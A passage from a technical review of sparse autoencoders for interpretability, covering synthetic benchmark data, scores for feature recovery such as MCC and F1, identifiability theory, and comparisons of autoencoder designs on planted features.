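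A much larger offset can prevent many latents from training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the offset by $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Before training, a latent that points away from a large mean gets a negative score on every input, so it never fires and receives no gradient. They derive that the share of such latents is about $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, with $C \approx 4.26$ for 100,000 samples. The share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and about 39% at $\gamma = 15$. The share measured on synthetic activations with a single dominant dimension followed this curve closely.

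The ratio $\gamma$ is below 1 for the language model GPT-2 and about 15 for the protein model AlphaFold3. Dictionaries could be trained without dead latents on all the language models in the main comparison, so a small bias is a defensible choice for imitating them. Imitating a protein model calls for a large bias, or for subtracting the mean before training, which removed nearly all of the dead latents that the offset caused.

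### A dictionary that is too narrow on purpose

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for a SynthSAEBench dictionary, which leaves it short of latents, as they expect dictionaries for language models to be. This shortage encourages latents to mix features, because a latent that combines parts of several features can reduce the reconstruction error more than one that represents a single feature. They regard this as the problem that better dictionary designs should solve, not as a flaw in the test.

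In Korznikov's data, the dictionary's width and L0 match the planted features, so a failure there can't be due to limited capacity. A failure on SynthSAEBench is closer to what users of real SAEs face, but it could come from the dictionary's narrow width, the feature hierarchy or the training procedure, and telling these apart takes further experiments.

A narrow dictionary can still get a perfect score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* constructs one from the 4,096 most frequent planted directions, with their exact activations. It assumes that training favours frequent features, so it treats these as the features that trained dictionaries can learn and the other 12,288 as features they can't. The appropriate L0 is then below 34, since some of the features active on a sample are among those 12,288. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for most of their experiments with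 altered data.

### Settings of the main studies

Crosstalk in this table is $\sqrt{(k-1)/D}$, which ignores differences in strength.

| Study | Features in dimensions | Active on average | Firing frequencies | Strengths | Dependence | Crosstalk | Latents per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 in 256 | 5 | exponential decay | uniform, 0 to 1 | intended, probably absent | 0.13 | 1 in basic runs |
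| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 in 768 | 10 | equal | shifted exponential | none | 0.11 | 16 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | equal or log-uniform | log-normal | none | 0.44 | 1 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026 | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | Zipfian, exponent 0.5 | rectified Gaussian | weak correlation, trees, exclusion | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2026 | 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 | 60 | equal to Zipfian, exponent 1 | log-normal | none | 0.28 | 1 |

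The hardest dataset on one measure can be easy on another. Korznikov's dataset has by far the most crosstalk, but its features are independent. SynthSAEBench has moderate crosstalk and a hierarchy of features.

### How anyone could tell whether the data is realistic

Researchers can measure a real model's activations but not its features, so they can check only some of these settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their activations, 28 on average with a standard deviation of 5, to layer 10 of Pythia-160m. This constrains the settings only weakly, because 34 nearly perpendicular features with strengths around 4.8 produce a vector of length 28, and so do 136 features at half that strength.

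The level of superposition is an estimate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a billion random directions would have a crowding score of roughly 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with a little over 2,000 dimensions. Nobody knows whether a billion is right, but the score depends on the logarithm of the number of features, so a wrong guess changes it little. With ten million features the score would be about 0.11, and with a hundred billion about 0.14. The assumption that real features point in random directions is riskier, because related features may cluster.

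The generator uses 16,384 features for speed. At that size it produces 100 million samples in about five minutes, compared with four hours for a million features.

Evidence about firing frequencies is indirect. Power laws in natural language support a long tail but do not determine its exponent. Korznikov and colleagues justify their log-uniform distribution by citing the long-tailed activations of SAEs trained on real models. This is somewhat circular, because those frequencies belong to latents, and whether latents correspond to features is what is being tested. There is even less evidence about correlation and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the superposition. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to model, and they leave out features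 that need more than one direction.

Their main argument for realism is that dictionaries behave on this data much as they do on language models. On both, for example, Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents despite poor reconstruction. This is encouraging, but different causes can produce the same behaviour. The pattern also persisted when they varied the correlations, the firing probabilities, the spread of strengths and the depth of the trees. The comparison between designs therefore does not depend on the values guessed for these properties, which also means that its agreement with language models cannot show which values are right.

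The level of recovery varies much more than the ranking. Choi and colleagues write that it is unclear which of their 16 configurations is closest to real activations. They suggest that such differences may explain why some earlier synthetic studies reported success and others reported failure.

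## Scoring how well planted features are recovered

Studies of recovery can also disagree because they measure it differently. MMCS, the score from 2022, uses only directions and allows several features to share a closest latent. Later studies added both direction scores that treat shared latents differently and separate scores for firing.

### Scores for directions

Korznikov and colleagues report the share of planted features that have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one decoder direction, rather than an average.

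The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) lets each latent serve only one feature. With $L$ latents and $G$ planted features,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,G)}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lvert\cos(w_j,d_i)\rvert$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness. To compute it, they match each latent to the planted feature it aligns with best, then divide the number of different features matched by the number of latents.

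Suppose there are three planted features at right angles to each other, and a dictionary has learned the three latents in this table of cosines:

| | Latent 1: $f_1$ | Latent 2: $0.9f_1+0.436f_2$ | Latent 3: $(f_2+f_3)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.436 | 0.707 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |

- MMCS averages the highest value in each row: (1 + 0.707 + 0.707)/3 ≈ 0.80.
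- MCC pairs each feature with the latent of the same number: (1 + 0.436 + 0.707)/3 ≈ 0.71.
- Uniqueness is 2/3, because latents 1 and 2 both pick $f_1$.
- The share above 0.8 is 1/3, because only $f_1$ has a latent that close.

MMCS is higher than MCC because it matches latent 3 to two features. MCC uses one-to-one matching, so latent 3 can be matched to only one of them, and the other is matched to latent 2, which mostly points at $f_1$. Latent 3 adds nothing to the threshold score, but at a threshold of 0.7 all three features would pass. If latent 2 were an exact copy of latent 1, MCC would fall to 0.57 and the other three scores would stay the same.

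Very different dictionaries can also have the same average. An MCC of 0.71 could mean that every latent is 45 degrees off, or that 71% of the latents are perfect and the rest are useless. The share of latents scoring above 0.8 would be zero in the first case and 71% in the second, so it helps to report that share along with the MCC.

MCC also ignores sign, so it counts a latent that points exactly away from a feature as a perfect match. But an SAE's latents normally have non-negative activations, so such a latent can't represent positive amounts of the feature. MMCS and Korznikov's threshold score keep the sign.

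### Where MCC comes from

MCC was already used in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden source signals from mixtures of them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) used it to compare learned signals with known sources and, when the sources were unknown, to compare training runs that started from different random values. Both uses averaged correlations between signals over a dataset, which is why the score is called the mean correlation coefficient.

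O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two ways, once on the latents' activations and once on the dictionary directions, using Pearson correlations for both. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used absolute cosines between directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow them. In work on SAEs, "MCC" can therefore mean a score for directions or for activations.

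Correlated features can inflate the activation version. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) works through a case with three sources. One latent copies the first source, while the other two both report the sum of the second and third. MCC is 0.80 if the second and third sources are uncorrelated and 0.91 if their correlation is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the correlation does, although the latents mix the sources just as badly throughout. Cosines between directions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) deals with it differently, by picking the best latent for each concept on one dataset and scoring it on another in which the concepts are independent. (This version also drops the one-to-one rule.)

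### What a random dictionary scores

A planted feature will be fairly close to something in any large dictionary. For random directions in $D$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two of them follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. If $F_D$ is its cumulative distribution function, the best absolute cosine among $L$ random latents averages

$$1-\int_0^1 \big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{L}\,dx$$

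This works out as follows:

| Random latents | Best cosine, sign kept | Best cosine, sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in 8 dimensions | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 512 in 256 dimensions | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 4,096 in 768 dimensions | 0.13 | 0.14 |

One-to-one matching lowers these values a little. For two random sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions, the expected MCC is roughly 0.6.

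Some reported scores are close to these floors. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for an L1 autoencoder. The 0.63 is about what random directions would get, so it does not show partial recovery. Choi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.18 with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, which is also close to the floor of nearly 0.15.

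Random latents get a much lower threshold score in high dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues cite a bound of $e^{-D\tau^2/2}$ on the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with a given feature. For $\tau = 0.8$ in their 100 dimensions, this is about $10^{-14}$, so even 3,200 latents have practically no chance of matching a feature by luck. In 8 dimensions, 16 random latents would match about 7% of the features at the same threshold, or 14% if the sign of the cosine were ignored.

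Uniqueness can be high even by chance. Matching each of 4,096 latents to one of 16,384 features at random covers about 3,620 different features, which gives a uniqueness of 0.88. A high value therefore shows that the latents are spread across many features, but they may still represent those features poorly.

### Dictionaries with too few or too many latents

MCC divides by the smaller of the latent and feature counts, so in a narrow dictionary, features without a latent don't lower the score. A dictionary made of SynthSAEBench's 4,096 most frequent planted directions has an MCC and uniqueness of 1, but only 25% of the 16,384 features pass the threshold, and MMCS is about 0.35. MCC measures how good the latents are, while the pass rate and MMCS measure how much of the planted set the dictionary contains.

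Song and colleagues trained 80 latents on data with 800 features and got an MCC of 0.75. They say the score is low because the dictionary cannot represent all the features. But 80 latents that each pointed exactly at a different feature would have scored 1, so the latents themselves must have been inaccurate.

Surplus latents in a wide dictionary do not lower its MCC against the planted features. With 160 latents for 80 features, Song and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.95 against the planted features but only 0.77 between training runs. They attribute the gap to different runs settling on different latents when several can match the same feature about equally well. But the comparison with the planted features also averages over only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160. If 80 latents agreed perfectly between runs and the other 80 had an average cosine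 of 0.54, the MCC between runs would also be 0.77.

Recovery also depends on how frequent the features are, which a single average would not show. In another of their experiments, 800 features formed ten clusters with Zipfian frequencies, and recovery was better in the common clusters. The dictionary had 80 latents, and the number in each cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two.

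### Latents as detectors

Firing scores measure how well a latent detects its feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature closest in direction, then count the feature as detected whenever the latent's activation is above zero. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

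Suppose a feature is present in 1,000 of 100,000 samples, and its latent fires on 1,200 samples, 900 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall 0.90 and F1 0.82. If the latent fired on 3,000 samples, still 900 of them correctly, precision would drop to 0.30 and F1 to 0.45.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random sample with the feature gets a higher activation than a random sample without it, with ties counting half. In the same example, AUROC falls only from 0.95 to 0.94 if the false firings are as strong as the true ones. The extra 1,800 false alarms are twice the number of hits (900), but only about 2% of the 99,000 samples without the feature. A detector for a rare feature can therefore have a high AUROC and still usually be wrong when it fires.

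The same effect is weaker in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's linear probes. On the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes have a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. The probes had labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, while the SAE's latents had neither, so the gap reflects the difficulty of learning without labels as well as any flaw in the dictionary.

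F1 also needs a baseline, which depends on how often the feature occurs. A latent that always fires has an F1 of 0.57 for a feature present in 40% of samples and 0.001 for one present in 0.05%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a more demanding control, an SAE with random weights and a threshold tuned to match the trained SAE's L0.

### Right directions with wrong firings

A dictionary can have perfect directions and still fire wrongly. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the activation without its bias is (8.2, 8.0). Child 2, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), is absent, but the activation's projection onto that direction is 1.5. An encoder that used the true directions and a plain ReLU would therefore give child 2 a positive activation. A higher threshold would remove this false firing but could miss features that are present but weak.

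O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders in isolation by giving them the true dictionary. Their data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. Any direction score would be perfect here, but the encoders differed in how well their activations matched the planted strengths. An encoder with a hidden layer had an MCC nearly 10% higher than a standard SAE encoder, and solving for the best activations on each sample scored highest. Part of that method's advantage may come from sign, because the planted strengths could be negative, and a ReLU latent that perfectly tracked only the positive ones would have a correlation of just 0.73 with its feature.

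The two kinds of score can also respond differently to the number of active latents (L0). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily for four of the five designs and peaked at an L0 of around 25 to 30 for Matryoshka autoencoders, while MCC rose gently or levelled off. Choosing L0 by MCC alone could therefore produce latents that fire far too often.

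Conversely, a latent that blends a child feature with its parent can have a high F1 but a low cosine with the child's direction. If it blends the two equally and fires exactly when the child does, its F1 is 1 but its cosine is only 0.71.

Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents is a useful check on the scores. It ruins the reconstruction but leaves MCC unchanged, because MCC ignores which encoder unit belongs to which direction. F1 falls sharply if latents are matched to features by direction, but stays the same if they are matched by firing. Some language-model benchmarks also fail to detect the shuffle. In the same audit, sparse-probing accuracy on an SAE for Gemma-2-2b was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it.

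### Whether a matched direction has the right effect

Researchers also use latents to change what a network does, and neither kind of score tests how well they work for this. This test needs a network that turns the activations into an output, so it can be done with a trained toy model but not with purely synthetic activations.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* matches latents to features by absolute cosine, then intervenes by removing a latent's contribution (ablation) or adding its direction (steering). Both changes pass through the toy model's real output stage, including the ReLU. Ablation does nothing if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present, even if the latent's direction matches the feature well.

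The paper's software tests also exposed the sign problem. In one check, the matched latent pointed away from its feature, with a weight of −0.82. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, and the ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. An intervention test therefore has to restore the sign that the matching discarded. The original multi-threaded runs were later repeated deterministically, so it is safer to rely on the paper's design than on its first set of counts.

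Steering along a feature's true direction can still have side effects. In the three-arrow model, adding A's true direction while B is equally active makes both features read at half strength. This comes from superposition rather than the dictionary, so a fair test compares steering along the latent with steering along the planted direction.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studies language models, which have no planted directions to check latents against. It compares the observational scores of latents with the effect of setting those latents to zero, and finds that a latent with a stronger score does not always have a larger effect on the model's answer.

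## What theory predicts about recovery

A recovery score can be low either because training did not reach the dictionary with the lowest loss or because that dictionary is not the planted one. Theory helps to tell these cases apart by giving conditions on the data under which the planted dictionary has the lowest loss.

### What "identifiable" means

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training criterion determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of finding the dictionary from the problem of finding the right code (the list of latent activations) for an input when the dictionary is known.

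Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have more than one sparse code. In the three-arrow example with its added fourth direction, the activation for A and B at strength 1 has two exact codes, one using A and B and the other using only the fourth latent. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while different latents fire. The usual safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that two different sparse codes can't give the same activation.

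Nelson and colleagues also define a method as identifiable if independent training runs yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, which researchers can check on real models. A method that always recovers the true dictionary and codes passes this check, but so does one that makes the same mistake on every run.

### The classical result for L1

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) minimise the sum of absolute activations over dictionaries that reconstruct every sample exactly. Their probabilistic model has as many features as dimensions. Each feature fires independently with probability $p$, and its strength follows a standard normal distribution, so it can be negative.

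Two features are enough to show why the true dictionary can win. Let their directions have a cosine of $\mu$, and tilt direction 2 slightly away from direction 1, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Feature 2 at strength $c$ now needs $(1-\varepsilon\mu)c$ of the tilted direction plus $\varepsilon c$ of direction 1. The first part saves $\varepsilon\mu|c|$. The second part costs $\varepsilon|c|$ if feature 1 is off. If feature 1 is on, the extra amount raises or lowers an activation that is already there, and the random signs cancel on average. The average change in cost is therefore

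$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}|c|\;\big[(1-p)-\mu\big]$$

The tilt makes things worse as long as $\mu < 1-p$. For features that fire on 20% of samples, this means any cosine below 0.8.

With more features, Gribonval and Schnass replace $\mu$ by $\mu_2$. For each feature, they take the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with all the others, and $\mu_2$ is the largest of these values. If $\mu_2 < 1-p$ and the number of samples exceeds a constant times $K\log K$ for $K$ features, the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum, which a descent algorithm will find if it starts close enough. The theorem does not rule out other minima, although none appeared in two-dimensional simulations when the features were sparse and overlapped little.

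This guarantee does not cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. The sufficient condition applies only when the two are equal in number, and Gribonval and Schnass left the overcomplete case open. Random directions would fail the overlap condition in that case anyway, because $\mu_2$ for $K$ random directions in $D$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{(K-1)/D}$, which is at least 1 when $K > D$.

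Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a similar condition for wide dictionaries with non-negative activations, without assuming how the data arose. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For two latents, it uses latent 2's activations on the inputs where latent 1 is off, after subtracting latent 2's mean over all inputs and scaling so that the lowest possible value is −1. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these values. If the features are independent and sparse, the range runs from −1 to beyond 1, so any cosine satisfies the condition. If feature 2 is a child of feature 1, it is off whenever feature 1 is off, so the only value is −1 and the cosine would have to be 1. A dictionary that recovers a parent and child with different directions therefore can't be optimal, which is one source of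 the error called absorption. Mutually exclusive features are stable at any angle if all of them are off on at least half the inputs.

### The unified theory

Tang and colleagues analyse many dictionary designs together. They assume that activations are exact sums of unit-length feature directions, weighted by non-negative strengths, and that features fire independently. They omit biases, and their main loss has no sparsity penalty. They then replace this loss with a simpler one that counts only samples with a single active feature.

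The replacement is accurate only for extremely sparse data. If each of $n$ features fires with probability $q$, the two losses differ by at most $n^2q^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any sample. The theorem covers $q$ up to $1/n$, but at $q = 1/n$ the bound equals $C$, which is trivial. The bound becomes useful when $nq$, the average number of active features, is well below 1.

The true directions are a global minimum of the simplified loss, with zero error, if no two of them have a positive cosine and the dictionary has at least one latent per feature. If some cosines are positive, Tang and colleagues bound the error of the true dictionary by $n^2M^2$ times the total weight of the features, where $M$ is the largest cosine and a feature's weight grows with its frequency and strength. On their benchmark, with 1,000 features and $M = 0.1$, this bound is 10,000 times the loss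 of a dictionary that always outputs zero.

Other dictionaries can also reach zero loss. For example, two perpendicular features, $d_1$ and $d_2$, can be reconstructed by two latents that don't match them. Latent 1 reads along $d_1+d_2$ and writes $d_1$. Latent 2 reads along $d_2-d_1$ and writes $d_2-d_1$. Feature 1 alone activates only latent 1, which gives $d_1$. Feature 2 alone activates both latents, and their outputs add up to $d_2$. Both reconstructions are perfect, even though latent 1 fires for both features and latent 2 points along neither. If both features fire together at strength 1, the output is $2d_1$ instead of $d_1+d_2$. Ordinary data would reveal this error, but the simplified loss leaves out samples where the features fire together.

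Training can also get stuck. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to both of two perpendicular features and outputs half of each, while a second latent is dead. The loss is 1 instead of 0, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower it as long as the same latents fire. They call such a point a spurious partial minimum. According to their theorem, one exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents that gives some latent two or more.

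That seems too broad, because the example gives both features equal weight. If feature 2 fires more often, the blend is no longer stationary, and the shared latent turns towards feature 2 until it hardly responds to feature 1. This leaves one feature lost and one latent unused, which is still a bad outcome but a different error from a stable blend.

### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues built a synthetic test, the Linear Representation Bench, to match their assumptions. Each of its 1,000 features fires on 1% of samples, ten times the theory's limit of $1/n$. Only about one sample in 2,000 has fewer than two active features.

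A feature counts as recovered if the encoder weights of some latent, rather than its decoder direction, have an absolute cosine above 0.95 with the feature. With 16,000 latents, the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 84% to 85% of the features. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none, and their average best cosines were 0.21 and 0.24, not far above the value of about 0.15 expected for random directions.

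Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to the many solutions with low loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the TopK autoencoder had just as many latents and found most of the features. The choice of L1 penalty may be another cause. In the 2022 Conjecture experiments, an L1 autoencoder recovered nearly all the features on comparable data, but only within a limited range of penalties.

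As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a loss term that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows. In their test, these were 100 of the planted directions. Recovery of the remaining features rose from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK and from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK. When features fired half as often, anchoring raised JumpReLU's recovery from 11.8% to 74.8%. On a language model, the researcher would need to have trustworthy directions already.

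The choice of $k$ mattered more for TopK. With ten features active on average, it recovered all the features at $k=32$, 94% at $k=64$ and 87% at $k=128$. This may explain why recovery rose to 99% when 100 features were active at a time, although theory based on extreme sparsity would predict a fall. The paper labels that run as the sparsest, but its labels must be firing rates, since the row marked 0.01 repeats the results for the default data.

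### Features that shrink or vanish

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) analyze the best autoencoder for inputs in which several features fire. They assume that the autoencoder has no biases or L1 penalty and that its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the overlapping features form pairs of opposites or regular polygons, they derive a closed-form solution in which the latents point along the features' true directions. The code is then $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wf)$, where $W$ is the matrix of those directions and $f$ contains the features' true strengths.

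One of their examples uses the three arrows A, B and C at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder computes 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 for A, 0 for B and −0.3 for C. The ReLU sets C's value to 0, so A shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3 and both B and C are lost.

The encoder causes only part of the error. Equal amounts of all three arrows cancel, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce exactly the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. No method could recover the 0.3 missing from each feature, and even a perfect sparse solver would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The encoder causes the autoencoder's further losses, from 0.4 to 0.3 and from 0.2 to 0.

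These losses disappear as features become so rare that they almost never fire together. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is then optimal if no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and uniquely optimal if there are also as many latents as features. At most $2D$ directions in $D$ dimensions can meet the cosine condition. Their synthetic test breaks it, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, but the trend still agrees with the theory, since each latent responded to fewer features as features became rarer.

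For denser data, the closed form holds only if the number of latents is also limited. With twice as many latents as dimensions, the coordinate axes and their opposites again give zero error, and this loss has no sparsity penalty to rule them out. The true feature directions generally give a nonzero error when several features are active, so they are not optimal.

### The reweighted loss

An autoencoder's loss measures errors in the activation, while the researcher cares about errors in the code. If the code is wrong by $e$, the loss sees only $\lVert We\rVert^2$ instead of $\lVert e\rVert^2$. Cui and colleagues try to narrow this gap by weighting the coordinates of the activation:

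$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Gamma(x-\hat{x})\rVert^2, \qquad \Gamma = \text{diag}(\gamma_1,\ldots,\gamma_D)$$

Coordinates that mostly carry one feature get weights near 1, and coordinates that mix many features get smaller weights. The mixing in a real model is unknown, so the method uses variance as a proxy and sets $\gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha}$, where $s_i$ is the variance and $\alpha$ is tunable.

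On synthetic data, reweighting reduced the error in estimating the true feature strengths when many features were active, with similar reconstruction error. On the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, with $\alpha=1$, it raised the score for how well a latent's written description predicts when it fires by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9 points. Baseline scores were between 72% and 80%. This score is a proxy, so the gain does not establish that the latents are closer to the model's features.

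Reweighting can't restore information that superposition has destroyed. If $We=0$, as with equal errors on the three arrows, then $\Gamma We=0$ for any weights. Reweighting should also help little when features point in random directions, because each coordinate then mixes nearly all the features.

### The amortisation gap

A sparse autoencoder computes its code with one linear map and one nonlinearity. Classical sparse coding instead solves an optimisation problem for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the two codes, and it can remain even when the dictionary is exactly right.

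Let A fire at strength 1 and B at ½ in the three-arrow model. Reading along the true directions gives A = 1 − ¼ = ¾, B = ½ − ½ = 0 and C = −¾, so the encoder reports only A. A solver can continue from there:

| Step | What the solver does | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds the strongest reading, A | 3/4 | 0 |
| 2 | subtracts that from the activation and reads again: B is strongest | 3/4 | 3/8 |
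| 3 | repeats: A is strongest | 15/16 | 3/8 |
| 4 | repeats: B is strongest | 15/16 | 15/32 |

The values approach 1 and ½, the correct code.

No other choice of encoder weights would fix every case. Suppose latent A takes the dot product of its input with a vector $w$. It must return 1 for A alone and 1 for A and B together, so $w\cdot B=0$. By the same argument, $w\cdot C=0$. But the three arrows sum to zero, so $w\cdot A=0$ as well, and the latent can't return 1 for A. A bias does not help, because the output must be correct at every strength. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if features outnumber dimensions and two or more can fire together, a single linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover every sparse code exactly.

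That theorem requires perfect recovery on all codes, but typical inputs are easier. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies on-off features and a ReLU readout with a suitable bias. If the feature directions overlap little and cover the space almost evenly, the readout identifies the active features with high probability, as long as at most on the order of $D/\log n$ are active. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) similarly finds that about $k\log n$ dimensions are enough to read $k$ active features linearly on a given input, while a guarantee for all inputs at once needs a number of dimensions that grows with $k^2$.

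A poor dictionary may harm recovery more than a poor encoder does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested autoencoders on new combinations of planted features. An iterative solver recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but still fell short with the autoencoder's dictionary. A poor encoder can itself lead to a poor dictionary, because the decoder learns from the codes the encoder supplies. When O'Neill and colleagues trained everything from scratch, sparse coding also learned better directions than the autoencoder, by about 10%.

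### What to expect on the common testbeds

None of the main synthetic datasets is sparse enough for the theorems that assume one active feature at a time. The last column below divides the number of active features by $D/\ln n$, following Ivanitskiy and colleagues. This ratio omits the constant, so the values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Data | Active features | Features per dimension | Independent firing | Active ÷ ($D/\ln n$) |
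|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Representation Bench | 10 | 1.3 | yes | 0.09 |
| Conjecture, 2022 | 5 | 2 | probably | 0.12 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 21 | no | 0.43 |
| Choi and colleagues | 60 | 4 to 16 | yes | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 32 | yes | 1.6 |

On the first two datasets, a suitable autoencoder should succeed, so a failure suggests a problem with its design or settings. On Korznikov's data, even an autoencoder with the true directions is expected to make frequent activation errors. On SynthSAEBench, linear probes detect the common features almost perfectly, so detecting them is not the main obstacle. The hierarchy is a more serious obstacle, because Dorrell's condition implies that a different dictionary has a lower L1 loss than the planted one.

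Small trained toy models can come closest to meeting the theory's assumptions, since the experimenter can make features very rare and training tends to push their directions apart. Hidden Markov processes are furthest from meeting them, because the probabilities of the hidden states are usually all above zero and so not sparse. Chess positions are sparse, with at most 32 of the 768 piece-on-square properties holding at once. Othello positions are less so, with 34 of 128 holding after 30 moves. In both games, properties of the same square also exclude one another, since a square can hold only one piece. No theorem here guarantees recovery under those conditions, so a failure would not contradict the theory.

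## Comparing dictionary architectures on synthetic data

Theory gives conditions under which the planted dictionary has the lowest loss, but it doesn't establish which autoencoder design gets closest to that dictionary in practice. Two studies from 2026 compared designs, and their rankings conflict. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders learned the best latents. On data with much more crosstalk, Korznikov and colleagues found that plain TopK autoencoders recovered far more features than the other designs, and that Matryoshka autoencoders were among the designs that failed.

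### Five designs on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. Each had the recommended 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and ran each setting with five random seeds. L1 and JumpReLU have a penalty weight instead of a direct setting for L0, so a controller adjusted the weight during training until L0 reached the target.

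The Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best in both direction (MCC up to 0.78) and firing (F1 up to about 0.88), but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For most designs, results varied too little across the five seeds to show in the plots, so chance does not explain the ranking. No design reached the linear probes' F1 of 0.974.

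Recall rises with L0 and precision falls, and counting explains much of this. A sample has 34 active features on average. If every latent stands for a different feature, an autoencoder with an L0 of 45 averages at least 11 false firings per sample, so at most 76% of its firings can be correct. With an L0 of 15, it can detect at most 15 of the 34 features on average, however good its directions are.

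Matryoshka's scores drop at low L0, apparently because many latents almost never fire. The usual remedy trains these latents to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. This target is poorly suited to the first 128 latents, which must also reconstruct the input without the rest of the dictionary and so leave a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used a separate error for each group of latents, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. Matching Pursuit had no dead latents at any setting.

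The overall pattern held when the data's statistics changed, with one exception. When the features' strengths varied widely, the L1 autoencoder had the best MCC of all five designs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

### How Matching Pursuit works

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no encoder weights or biases. It uses only its decoder directions $w_i$, each of length one, and picks latents one at a time:

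1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, $r_0 = x$.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual: $l_t = \arg\max_i\, w_i\cdot r_t$.
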